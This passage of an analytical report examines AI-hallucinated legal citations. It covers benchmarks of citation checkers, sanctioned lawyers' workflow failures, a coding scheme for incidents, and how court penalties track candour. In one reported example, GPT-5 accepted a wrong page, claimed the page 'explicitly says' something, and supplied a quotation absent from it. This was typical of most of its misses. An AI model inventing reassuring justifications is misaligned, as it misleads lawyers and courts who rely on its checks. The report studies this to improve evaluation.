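| 5% | 42 / 380 | 10% | 31 / 61 | 34% |
| 2% | 17 / 392 | 4% | 13 / 63 | 17% |

Low precision isn't always a serious problem. At the 2% rate, Claude Code would raise about 1.5 flags on average in a 20-citation brief, which a lawyer could check in a few minutes. The GPT-5 agent would raise about eight, nearly all of them wrong, and many lawyers would soon stop checking them. But Claude Code would miss more than a third of the false citations, so unflagged citations can't be treated as verified.

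Checkers for scientific references have the same problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five tools on 104 references that had been verified by hand. The tool with the highest recall caught 32 of the 33 problematic references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a larger test, estimates that if 2% of references are false, only about 16% of the flags from the most precise independent tool it compared would be correct.

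Giving a model more databases to search can make it flag more genuine references. With access to three databases, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references but also flagged 48% of the genuine ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Kim and colleagues got better results by running a rule-based checker first and sending only the uncertain references to a language model. The best version caught 99% of the false references and flagged under 4% of the genuine ones, but they treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the rule-based checker alongside the benchmark.

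### Does the case support the claim?

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested step 5 on its own. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole document if the citation gave no page. It had to decide whether the source supported the claim. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs.

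Verma created errors at three levels of difficulty. The easy ones replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. The medium ones, available only for the opinions, replaced it with another case cited earlier in the same document. The hard ones kept the right case but changed the page number. Fourteen model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and 74% to 93% of the medium ones. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

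| Model | Wrong pages caught: opinions / briefs | Genuine citations flagged: opinions / briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% / 54% | 4% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% / 83% | 11% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% / 82% | 13% / 14% |
| GPT-4o | 61% / 80% | 35% / 51% |

One opinion cited page 364 of a case about Donald Trump's casinos for the rule that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number to 371, a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation, claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar, and gave a quotation that isn't on the page. About two thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed came with an invented explanation like this, which would probably reassure a lawyer who read only the explanation.

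Most of the hard examples included a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. A plain text search would have found the problem, so it seems unwise to rely on a language model's judgment to check quotations.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and check the specific page. All of them caught more wrong pages but also flagged more genuine citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag any citation but no better at telling wrong ones from genuine ones. That seems too pessimistic for Claude Opus 4.6, whose recall on briefs rose from 54% to 77% while the share of genuine citations it flagged rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%.

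A wrong page number is a milder error than a misrepresented authority, because the case usually supports the claim on another page. The medium errors are closer to what lawyers get sanctioned for, and the models caught most of them. But a rule chose the replacement cases, and a chatbot's misreading may be more persuasive than those replacements. Some of the errors may not be errors, since three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time on a small sample.

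Neither legal test includes the models that did best on the Thai statutes, such as Claude Fable 5.1, so today's best checkers may well do better than these figures.

### When similar models draft and check

A checker can also fail because it makes the same mistakes as the tool that wrote the draft. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. When a model graded a less accurate one, it tended to mark wrong answers as correct if it made the same mistakes itself.

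The choice of checking model matters much more for some steps than for others. If a chatbot invents a case, a database lookup won't find it, no matter which model runs the search. But if the chatbot overstates a real holding in a plausible way, a similar model may miss the error.

There is little evidence for using a different model as the checker, though the idea seems sensible. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest other model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The weakest outside model did no better than the model that wrote the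 material.

Neither legal test shows how well GPT-5 would check a brief that GPT-5 had written. Liu and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-32B, to alter the quotations and holdings in the briefs, and Verma swapped citations by rule.

### Who can afford to check

A checker can't verify a citation if it can't open the opinion. About 10% of the citations in the briefs Liu and colleagues collected were not on CourtListener, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The test excerpts contained 132 such citations, all genuine. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. The weaker models seem to have treated a missing record as proof that the case was fake.

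For many cases, only the commercial databases have the official page numbers, even when the opinion itself is free. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. This only partly explains why wrong pages were the hardest errors to find, because the models still accepted many of the citations when Verma gave them the text of the wrong page.

People without lawyers are the least likely to have a Westlaw subscription, so the check works worst for them. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. A tribunal there could reasonably tell a litigant that checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII doesn't allow automated access by AI agents, so a free automated checker can't use it.

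Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents automatically at or before filing. This could spare opponents a lot of work, but false alarms would do the most harm to people who can't easily disprove them. A court that tried it should respond to a flag by looking for the case or asking for a copy, and should never reject a filing because of the flag.

### What an evaluation must report

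A checker's evaluation should give recall for each type of error, as in the tests of drafting tools and human reviewers. It should also give the number of false alarms per 100 genuine citations and state whether it counts citations, passages or whole documents. A buyer can then work out how many flags to expect in a typical brief. Someone has to inspect the apparent false alarms, because some of GPT-5's were human typos in the original briefs.

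The test should use whole briefs as well as excerpts. The median excerpt in LePhantomCite has two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. An agent that runs out of steps on a paragraph will probably do worse on a long document. Some of the errors should come from the same model that does the checking. If the checker also proposes corrections, which *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tests, evaluators should score the corrections separately, because a wrong one puts a new false citation into the draft.

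The report also needs to name the databases, the model and the date. In *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 through the same online service in May and again in September. The share of genuine references it flagged rose from 7% to 15%, although the model's name had not changed.

Finally, the evaluation should report how many citations the checker left undecided. Suppose a set of drafts has 1,000 citations, 20 of them false. The checker reaches a verdict on 800, which include 10 of the false ones, and catches 9 of those. Its developer could advertise a recall of 90%. If the lawyers assume the 200 undecided citations are fine, they will catch only 9 of the 20 false ones, or 45%. If they open all 200 and spot every error, they will catch 19, or 95%, but they will have to check a fifth of the citations by hand.

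## Workflow failures: how the work was divided and approved

Lawyers often write briefs in teams, sometimes across two firms. If everyone on the case thinks somebody else has run the citation checker, nobody runs it. A false citation can also look more reliable each time a colleague passes it on.

In the coding scheme, a case involves a workflow failure if a careful lawyer in the same position would probably have missed the error too, or if nobody had the job of checking. The codes below are an interpretation of the court orders and the lawyers' statements.

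### An AI outline sent to another firm

Two law firms represented Jackie Lacey in a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. In April 2025 they had a week to write a ten-page brief about which of the insurer's documents could stay confidential. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used AI to write an outline and emailed it to the other firm, K&L Gates. In a declaration quoted by the ABA Journal, he said he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, and admitted he had not told his colleagues about them.

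According to the sanctions order and sworn statements from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, turned the outline into a brief. He looked up the cases he had found himself but not the ones in the outline, because he thought Copeland's firm had already checked those. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, gave general comments. Copeland's firm had offered to finalise and file the brief, and Keech assumed, without asking, that this would include a citation check. Apparently nobody at either firm did one. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

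K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI legal research tools until they had trained on them. Neither Keech nor Vahedy had access to the tools, but the rule could not prevent lawyers from receiving AI-generated text by email.

The firms also had a second chance to check the brief when Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle the dispute, told them he could not confirm two of the authorities. The lawyers fixed those two and sent the brief back the same day with about six other AI errors still in it. Vahedy had checked only the replacements. Keech later wrote that any earlier citation check had obviously gone wrong, but that he had been confident the problem was limited to what Wilner had found.

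Wilner struck the briefs, refused the request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the other side's. The severity grade is G because Lacey lost the request through no fault of her own. The harm could have been greater, because Wilner had found the authorities persuasive and wrote that he had almost put them in an order. He discovered that some were fake only when he tried to read them.

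The workflow failure is known because the K&L Gates lawyers admitted relying on checks that nobody had agreed to make, and Wilner accepted their account.

### Three signatures and no second reader

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a family sued over a house fire they blamed on a hoverboard. Their three lawyers signed a motion in limine, which asks the judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. Eight of the nine cases it cited did not exist. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), Rudwin Ayala wrote the motion and uploaded it to MX2.law, an AI platform that appears to belong to his firm, Morgan & Morgan. He then typed requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine".

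The other two signers were Michael Morgan, Ayala's supervisor, and Taly Goody, a local lawyer. Neither received the motion before it went to the court. In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, Morgan (2025) said this was normal because Ayala had 15 years of experience and was responsible for the research, drafting and filing. Morgan added that he would have required a full check if he had known AI was involved. Ayala told him that he had mistakenly thought the platform could research and draft briefs by itself. The firm had trained its lawyers, including Ayala, when it introduced the platform two months earlier.

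Either of them might have noticed a problem by reading the motion. The judge pointed out that the citations to the fake cases had no page references and gave only the year, although the format for unpublished cases requires the full date. The other side raised the possibility that AI had been used on 29 January 2025, but the three lawyers apparently did not discover the mistake until the court's show-cause order eight days later. Ropes & Gray reports that the judge fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each.

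Under the scheme's strict rule, the coder records this as three skipped checks, not a workflow failure. Checking was Ayala's job, and he could have found the problem by looking up a single case. A careful lawyer in Morgan's or Goody's position would have asked to read the motion before letting anyone add a signature to it. The coder enters the habit of signing unseen motions as a latent condition. Evaluators should still pay close attention to it, because a motion with three signatures looks as if three people have checked it.

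Morgan's firm responded by adding a box to the platform that lawyers must click to acknowledge its limitations. This might make the next lawyer in Ayala's position more careful, but a signer who never opens the platform won't see the box.

### A policy that depended on people asking

The law firm Butler Snow defended Alabama's former prison commissioner against a lawsuit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in the state. In June 2023 the firm had warned all its lawyers that AI output could look perfectly researched and still be wrong. It required them to get written permission from the head of their practice group before using AI for research, and to check the results in full.

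In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes how Matthew Reeves, the assistant head of his group, used ChatGPT in May 2025 despite knowing about the policy. He used it to find cases for two fairly routine points and added the results to two motions without checking them. Five citations were false.

William Cranford, who had drafted both motions, read Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not normally check citations his supervisors added. William Lunsford, the head of the group, did not read the first motion. He skimmed the second and approved it within about fifteen minutes. He later admitted that he would have reviewed it more closely "if I was the sole reviewing attorney".

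Lunsford said he had never received a request to use ChatGPT, which could mean that nobody used it or, just as easily, that people used it without asking. Judge Anna Manasco found that the firm had acted reasonably and released it without a sanction. That may have been fair, but the firm's policy had no obvious way of catching a lawyer who ignored it.

More training might not have helped either. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place.

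The Butler Snow case also includes a count of good citations, which is unusual in the sanction record. Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check filings from cases in Alabama federal courts and the local appeals court in which any of the lawyers involved had appeared since April 2023. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications.

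The group's habit of trusting whoever added a citation seems to have worked well enough for years. Lunsford explained that he and Reeves took most of their citations from earlier briefs, so those cases had at least been through the process before. The habit became dangerous once Reeves took citations from ChatGPT, which makes it a good example of a latent condition.

The workflow failure is only potential, because the accounts conflict. Lunsford said everyone in the group understood that whoever added an authority had to check it, so the job was Reeves's. Manasco found that Lunsford had never required or asked anyone to do it. The firm conceded that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it. It also had no policy on whose names went on a filing. Cranford had mistakenly listed a colleague, Lynette Potter, on one motion.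 Potter said she knew nothing about it until the court issued its first show-cause order. Three days after that order, the court ordered her to explain herself too.

The severity grade is F because Manasco removed three lawyers and kept the case on hold for thirty days so that new ones could prepare.

### Local counsel at the last minute

A lawyer from another state often needs a local lawyer to sponsor them in a federal court and sign or file their papers. The local lawyer may know little about the case and get the brief when it is nearly due, as Cooper did in *Lexos*.

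Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief from the previous year that contained AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for the errors.

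Whether this was a workflow failure depends on what "last minute" means. In an hour, a lawyer could look up about 30 cases and their quotations at two minutes each, so a careful lawyer would probably have caught an invented case but could easily have missed a misrepresented one. With ten minutes, the only safe choices would have been to ask for more time or refuse to file. The case is therefore coded as a potential workflow failure, and a coder would want to know when the email was sent and how many citations there were.

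Some filings fail because lawyers pass them on unchecked, not because time is short. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), a new lawyer at a New York office used AI on a brief. The senior lawyer did not read the cases it cited, and her local co-counsel signed and filed it at her request without checking it either. The judge's staff found the errors, and Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports at least eight false citations. The senior lawyer then fired the new one, which did nothing about her own failure to check the brief or her co-counsel's. The judge complained that she had not explained why she did this rather than treat the mistake as a lesson.

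*Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides, Rubberstamping by Local Counsel* describes a local lawyer in Mississippi who had no AI policy because his two-lawyer firm did not use AI. His co-counsel used it and filed under his name. He admitted that he should at least have read the filings when the court's automatic notice arrived. Like K&L Gates, he was put at risk by a tool he had never used, so even an office that bans AI needs to ask where outside text came from.

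### The wrong draft

Some lawyers say they checked the brief but filed the wrong version. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted for using* (Belanger, 2025) mentions a Georgia lawyer who gave this explanation. A Nebraska lawyer who denied using AI also said he had uploaded a working draft.

Lawyers can certainly file the wrong draft. If that happened, the review may have been good but done on a different document. The remedy would be to check the exact file that will go to the court, after the last edit. But filing the wrong draft doesn't explain how false citations got into any draft.

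*Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case against Mike Lindell, shows why a coder should be careful with the explanation that someone uploaded the wrong file. Particle.news' *Judge Fines Two of Mike Lindell's Lawyers $3,000 Each for AI-Generated Errors* describes a motion with nearly 30 defective citations. At a hearing, Lindell's lawyer Christopher Kachouroff admitted that he had drafted the motion, run it through generative AI and failed to verify the citations. The judge treated the errors as negligence, not an inadvertent mistake. Even if someone did upload the wrong file, Kachouroff's admission shows that he skipped a check. Reason's *AI in Court* reports that the same case later led to a $5,000 sanction for repeated mis-citation, a pattern that one mixed-up file would not explain.

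A coder checking a lawyer's claim to have filed the wrong draft should look for the other draft, evidence of when the lawyer saved it, and correct citations in it. Innocent Chinweze, a New York lawyer, claimed that hackers had changed the citations in his filing. The judge noted that there was no evidence that the earlier, correct draft had ever existed, and Chinweze later withdrew the claim.

Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) reports that a California lawyer avoided a sanction for an "erroneously submitted" brief, partly because she corrected it quickly. The quick correction makes her account more believable but does not prove it, because a lawyer who had forgotten to check the brief might have acted just as quickly.

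### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges sign other people's work too. Clerks draft opinions, and lawyers often submit proposed orders. In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), Artigliere and Hamilton, a retired judge and a law professor, point out that judges have withdrawn orders after finding errors, some of them linked to staff work or unauthorised AI use.

In a California case that Reason describes, one side cited nonexistent cases and the other side's lawyer did not notice. That lawyer then gave the trial court a proposed order citing the same cases, and the court's order cited them too. The appeals court upheld the order because the lawyer who submitted the text had forfeited the right to challenge it. Both sides and the judge could have looked the cases up, but by the end the citations seemed to have everyone's approval.

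An error in a court order is harder to catch in time than one in a brief. The opponent and the judge both have a reason to read a brief before it has any effect, but an order can take effect as soon as the judge signs it, so the judge may be the last person who can catch the error before then. Georgia's highest court has urged trial judges to review proposed orders knowing that AI may have helped write them.

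These are the codes for the main cases:

| Case | How the false text got in | Who missed it | Workflow failure | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | Unlabelled AI outline from another firm | Lawyers at both firms | Known | G |
| *Wadsworth* | Lead lawyer used the firm's AI platform | Lead lawyer and two signers who never saw the motion | No | At least D |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Supervisor added ChatGPT's citations | Supervisor, signer and head of group | Potential | F |
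| Delaware brief | Unknown | Three lawyers, one of them local counsel | Potential | At least D |
| *Coomer* | Lawyer ran the motion through AI | The lawyer who drafted it, at least | Unknown | At least D |
| California order | Opposing lawyer's filing | The other lawyer and the trial judge | Potential | At least G (potential) |

### What lawyers say went wrong

Court orders often leave out working conditions, so researchers may be tempted to use lawyers' explanations as evidence. 404 Media collected such explanations from court files and found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. In seven of its 12 separate accounts, by a hand count, someone other than the signing lawyer had drafted or researched the text. Belanger reviewed 23 cases for Ars Technica and found that the most common excuse was that the lawyer did not know anyone had used AI. The two collections draw on the same database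 and share several cases, so adding them together would count some cases twice.

The explanations fit the scheme like this:

| Explanation | Example | What a coder could record | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant wrote it | A Florida lawyer new to appeals hired a freelance paralegal | Skipped check by the signer; unlabelled handover | Emails and drafts |
| Short deadline | An Indiana lawyer had three days and gave the brief to a paralegal | Time pressure | Court timetable; number of citations |
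| Illness or bereavement | A New York lawyer had recently lost her husband | Nobody to cover for her | Dates; who else was available |
| Missing staff | A Texas law clerk had to file for the first time | No trained substitute | Staff records |
| Software trouble | An Iowa lawyer could not log in to Westlaw | Limited research access | Support tickets |
| Ignorance of the tool | A South Carolina lawyer had a "naïve understanding" of Copilot | Lack of knowledge | Training records |

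The people giving these explanations faced penalties, so most entries in the third column should start as "potential". A coder can change an entry to "known" if the judge accepts the explanation or a document supports it. A lawyer's admission of skipping the check is more credible than the reason given for skipping it, because the admission is against the lawyer's interest.

The evidence also has to match the claim. The Texas lawyer blamed computer trouble, among other things, and submitted a $480 invoice for email repairs, a broken printer and the brightness of a screen. The invoice is decent evidence that the office had computer problems, but it doesn't explain why he read the draft without looking up the cases. Similarly, we can accept that the New York lawyer was grieving and still ask why the office had no one else to check a clerk's research.

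The record can easily obscure some true explanations. The Texas clerk wrongly thought that the response was due that day, so she may have rushed even though the court timetable would show no time pressure. A coder should record the mistaken deadline as a potential latent condition.

If a lawyer changes their account of what happened, the coder should keep both versions with their dates. Even a voluntary confession can be incomplete. *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI Hallucination Errors Doesn't Entirely* describes two North Carolina lawyers who wrote a bar journal article about their AI errors as part of an attempt to avoid sanctions. The court found them "less than fully forthcoming" about the number of errors.

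### Does a workflow failure excuse the signer?

One could object that this category excuses the people responsible. Cranford had a legal research database and a duty to use it, and "the group's habits" did not prevent him from looking up five citations.

The courts have held that each signer has a duty to check the filing. In *Wadsworth* the judge quoted the Supreme Court's phrase "nondelegable responsibility" and held that trusting an experienced colleague is no substitute for making some inquiry of one's own. Judge Manasco reached much the same result in Alabama, but she had to rely on the court's inherent powers because Rule 11 does not cover the kind of motion involved.

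Artigliere and Hamilton think she went too far. They note that two of the three lawyers did not know ChatGPT had been used, and they think the record shows a failure to communicate and verify, with no intent to deceive. They accept that whoever signs a filing is responsible for its contents, but doubt that relying on a partner's edits amounts to bad faith. The dispute is over how severely to punish the lawyers, and people on either side could agree on what went wrong.

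For a safety researcher trying to prevent the next error, it matters that all three signers in *Wadsworth* had a duty to check the citations and none did. Adding signers can make a brief more likely to go unchecked if each relies on the others. Suppose a lawyer who signs alone checks the citations 60% of the time, so 40% of briefs go unchecked. If three lawyers sign and each independently checks only 20% of the time, about 51% of briefs go unchecked (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are invented, but Lunsford admitted to relying on others in this way.

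The objection is right that firms might cite "workflow" to make a skipped check sound like nobody's fault. The scheme therefore records the signer's review failure separately, whatever else went wrong. In *Lacey*, Vahedy sensibly explained why he had trusted the outline but said this was no excuse.

### How to test a workflow

Testing each lawyer separately would probably have missed the problem in *Lacey*. Vahedy checked the cases he had found himself, so he might have done well on a practice draft that he knew was his to review. The evaluator has to test the whole team, with its usual division of work.

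One way to test a firm's workflow is to plant a few false citations in an outline that one office sends to another. The team then prepares the brief as usual, up to a practice filing that can't reach a court. At each handover, the evaluator records whether anyone asked where the citations came from, whether anyone looked them up, and who each person thought was responsible for checking them. If people disagree about who was responsible, the firm has found a weakness in its workflow, even if someone happened to catch the errors.

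The office should also record who added each citation, whether it came from a database, an old brief, a colleague or an AI tool, and who last opened the case and when. After any later edit by an AI tool, the citation should count as unchecked. The evaluator can pick 20 citations from a finished brief and see how many the office can trace.

It is less clear that such labels would make people check. Morgan said that he would have ordered a full check if he had known about the AI, but a claim made in hindsight is weak evidence. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Reeves's additions appeared as marked changes in one motion and as plain text in the other, and Cranford checked neither set. He could see from the marks that a supervisor had added the citations, and he trusted them for that reason. An evaluator could test the effect of labels by giving half the teams an outline labelled as AI-generated and the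 other half the same outline without a label, then comparing how many false citations each group catches.

Drills run under deadline would show when the process breaks down. The evaluator could deliver the same brief to local counsel a day, two hours or fifteen minutes before it is due, or run the drill when the usual assistant is away. For a brief with 27 citations, as in *Lacey*, looking up the cases and quotations would take about 54 minutes at the earlier estimate, and a full check more than seven and a half hours. A lawyer who gets that brief with fifteen minutes left should pass the drill if they refuse to file it or ask for an extension.

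Another drill would follow the practice filing. The evaluator would email the team that one citation looks wrong, without mentioning several other errors in the brief. A good team would recheck the whole brief, whereas the lawyers in *Lacey* corrected only what Wilner had mentioned. The drill is easy to run because it requires only the email and a brief with known errors.

Each drill yields one result per team, so a firm needs quite a few results to estimate how often its teams catch errors. If 12 of 20 teams catch the planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. A firm with only two or three teams would learn more from tracking where the brief went than from calculating a percentage.

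## Why penalties do not measure the failure

Fines are a poor way to rank these failures by seriousness, even though each is a number chosen by a judge who studied the case. Judges set penalties according to blame, which depends heavily on what the lawyer did after someone noticed the error. A lawyer who lies about two fake cases can therefore receive a harsher penalty than one who admits to citing fifteen.

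### How judges grade blame

In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case, Mike Sethi signed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases. His colleague William Rounds noticed them while preparing for the hearing, and Sethi asked the court to let him correct "typographical errors". According to his request, *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198, had been mistyped as "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742". At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then admitted minutes later that it was possible. Law graduates without licences had written the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

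The court fined both men $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said the discipline was this serious because of "this repeated failure of candor" and wrote that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had filed an honest motion to correct. Their clients had won. The case is probably a D on the severity index for filings, because the main harm was extra work for the court.

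The judges also explained that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally doesn't matter whether a false citation came from an AI tool or a person. This is a sensible approach to discipline, but it means the penalty contains almost no information about the model's error.

The Fifth Circuit also considered candour when it set a penalty. Heather Hersh had filed a reply brief with 16 false quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. She first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When the judges asked which ones, she named several legal databases, but they searched the case summaries there and did not find the quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked directly, and they did not believe her claim that she had used it only to organise her arguments. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*,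 Elrod (2026) fined her $2,500 and wrote that the court would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if she had been more forthcoming.

The penalty was much worse in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark case. Steven Feldman filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Joel MacMull, another defendant's lawyer, warned him privately. Feldman asked MacMull to check a corrected draft and claimed to have told the court about the errors when he had not. His answer to the show-cause order then contained another false quotation, and his next brief cited another nonexistent case. In February 2026, Judge Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. She also allowed MacMull to apply for legal fees.

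Failla weighed five factors before ending the case: bad faith, harm to the other side, whether there was a pattern, whether and when the lawyer corrected the misconduct, and whether he was likely to repeat it. The factors do not include the number of false citations or how hard they were to catch.

Colorado's *People v. Crabill* is an early example. The lawyer kept quiet about fake cases and then blamed an intern. The Presiding Disciplinary Judge's *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023) explains that Crabill had never drafted this kind of motion and did not read the cases ChatGPT gave him. Law Week Colorado's *Court Opinions* adds that six days after the hearing he admitted using ChatGPT, but he was still suspended. The Volokh Conspiracy's *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer Who Filed ChatGPT-Written Motion with Hallucinated Cases* concludes that the main problem seems to have been the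 cover-up.

Judges have a reason to say that candour reduces penalties, because they want other lawyers to confess. Their statements are good evidence of how they think about blame, but nobody has measured how much an early confession reduces the penalty, and it may not remove the penalty entirely. *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California considered even a single filing with fake citations enough for a sanction.

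### Disclosure failure as a fourth code

In a *disclosure failure*, the people responsible for a filing learn of an error in it and then hide, deny or repeat the error instead of correcting it. This is a fourth code alongside model, review and workflow failures, and it belongs in the scheme's field for conduct after discovery.

Coders can use the Ninth Circuit's account of proper disclosure as a convenient test. The lawyer must immediately tell the court and the other side, describe what was false, and explain how it got there. Replacing a fake case with a real one is not enough if the lawyer doesn't admit that the first never existed. Sethi replaced a citation this way in another case, even after the court had ordered him to explain himself.

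The coder measures time from when someone responsible learns of the error. Hersh's brief had been on file for about three months before the show-cause order, but the court accepted that she didn't know about the errors until then, so the coder doesn't count those months against her, though it does count her misleading answers.

Under the scheme's counting rule, Feldman's three filings are three incidents, and his false claim to have told the court is a disclosure failure in the first incident.

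The lawyer's knowledge is harder to code. Sethi and Rounds insisted they had honestly believed the typing-error explanation, but the court inferred from the circumstances that they had not. The coder can mark the disclosure failure as known, since the judges found it, but should note that the judges inferred the lawyers' state of mind.

Disclosure failures also make the other codes less reliable. Feldman claimed that AI citation checkers had introduced the false citations into his brief. If that were true, an evaluator would want to test those checkers. Failla found the explanation incoherent and concluded that AI had hallucinated the cases, but the opinion does not establish which tool produced them.

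An honest answer can be much more useful. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, the law firm Buchalter told an Oregon federal court that one of its lawyers was solely responsible for two hallucinated citations. He had used Microsoft's Copilot, but not intentionally for legal research. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that he was trying to improve the wording. An evaluator can turn that account directly into an editing test.

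### Similar errors, different penalties

Two Oregon cases, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* and *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, involved nearly the same number of errors. In *Couvrette*, a family dispute over a winery, the plaintiffs' three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real sources. In *Doiban*, one brief had at least 15 fabricated citations and nine false quotations, according to the opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026).

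Both courts even started from the same price list, which the Oregon Court of Appeals had introduced in December 2025: $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a false quotation or statement of law. Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) gives the calculations:

- *Couvrette*: 15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500
- *Doiban*: 15 × $500 + 9 × $1,000 = $16,500

By this measure the errors in *Doiban* were slightly worse. But the court reduced that fine to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and introduced new office procedures. In *Couvrette*, the judge added $94,704 for the other side's legal fees, bringing the total to $110,204, split between two lawyers. The judge also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

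The lawyers' conduct explains some of this difference. The defendants in *Couvrette* pointed out two fake cases on 4 April 2025. The plaintiffs' next brief, four weeks later, cited six more. Their lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, then filed amended briefs that deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support. The judge called this an attempted cover-up. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes the judge's complaint that the plaintiffs and their lawyers had not been "adequately forthcoming, candid or apologetic".

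But legal fees made up 86% of the total, and they depend on how many hours the opponents worked and what they charged. The fine alone was only about one and a half times the fine in *Doiban*. A researcher could report the ratio between the two penalties as 11 or 1.5, depending on which column of the database they used.

### Similar penalties, different errors

The fine in *Fletcher* was $2,500 for 21 false quotations and misrepresentations. Mealey's *Oregon Appeals Court Sanctions Attorney Over Fake Cites, Quotes* (2025) reports that a lawyer paid $2,000 for two fake citations and one fake quotation in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, the case that introduced the Oregon price list. At Oregon's prices, the 16 false quotations in *Fletcher* alone would have cost $16,000. A researcher who used fines to score severity would rate the two filings about equal, although the one in *Fletcher* had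 seven times as many errors and exposing them required much more reading.

Each lawyer's fine in *LNU* was the same as the fine in *Fletcher*, but the *LNU* lawyers were also barred from practising before the court for six months.

| Case | False content | After discovery | Money | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building* | 2 fabricated citations | Took responsibility promptly | No fine; gave up some fees | No formal sanction |
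| *Ringo* | 2 fabricated citations, 1 false quotation | Not coded | $2,000 | Brief struck, with permission to refile |
| *Fletcher* | 16 false quotations, 5 misrepresentations | Gave misleading answers | $2,500 | None in the order |
| *LNU* | 2 fabricated citations, 3 false quotations, 2 misrepresented authorities | Blamed typing errors, denied using AI | $2,500 each | Six-month suspension |
| *Doiban* | At least 15 fabricated citations and 9 false quotations | Explained in detail | $10,000 | Corrected brief required |
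| *Couvrette* | 15 fabricated citations, 8 false quotations priced by the court | Deleted the fakes without explanation | $110,204 | Claims dismissed |

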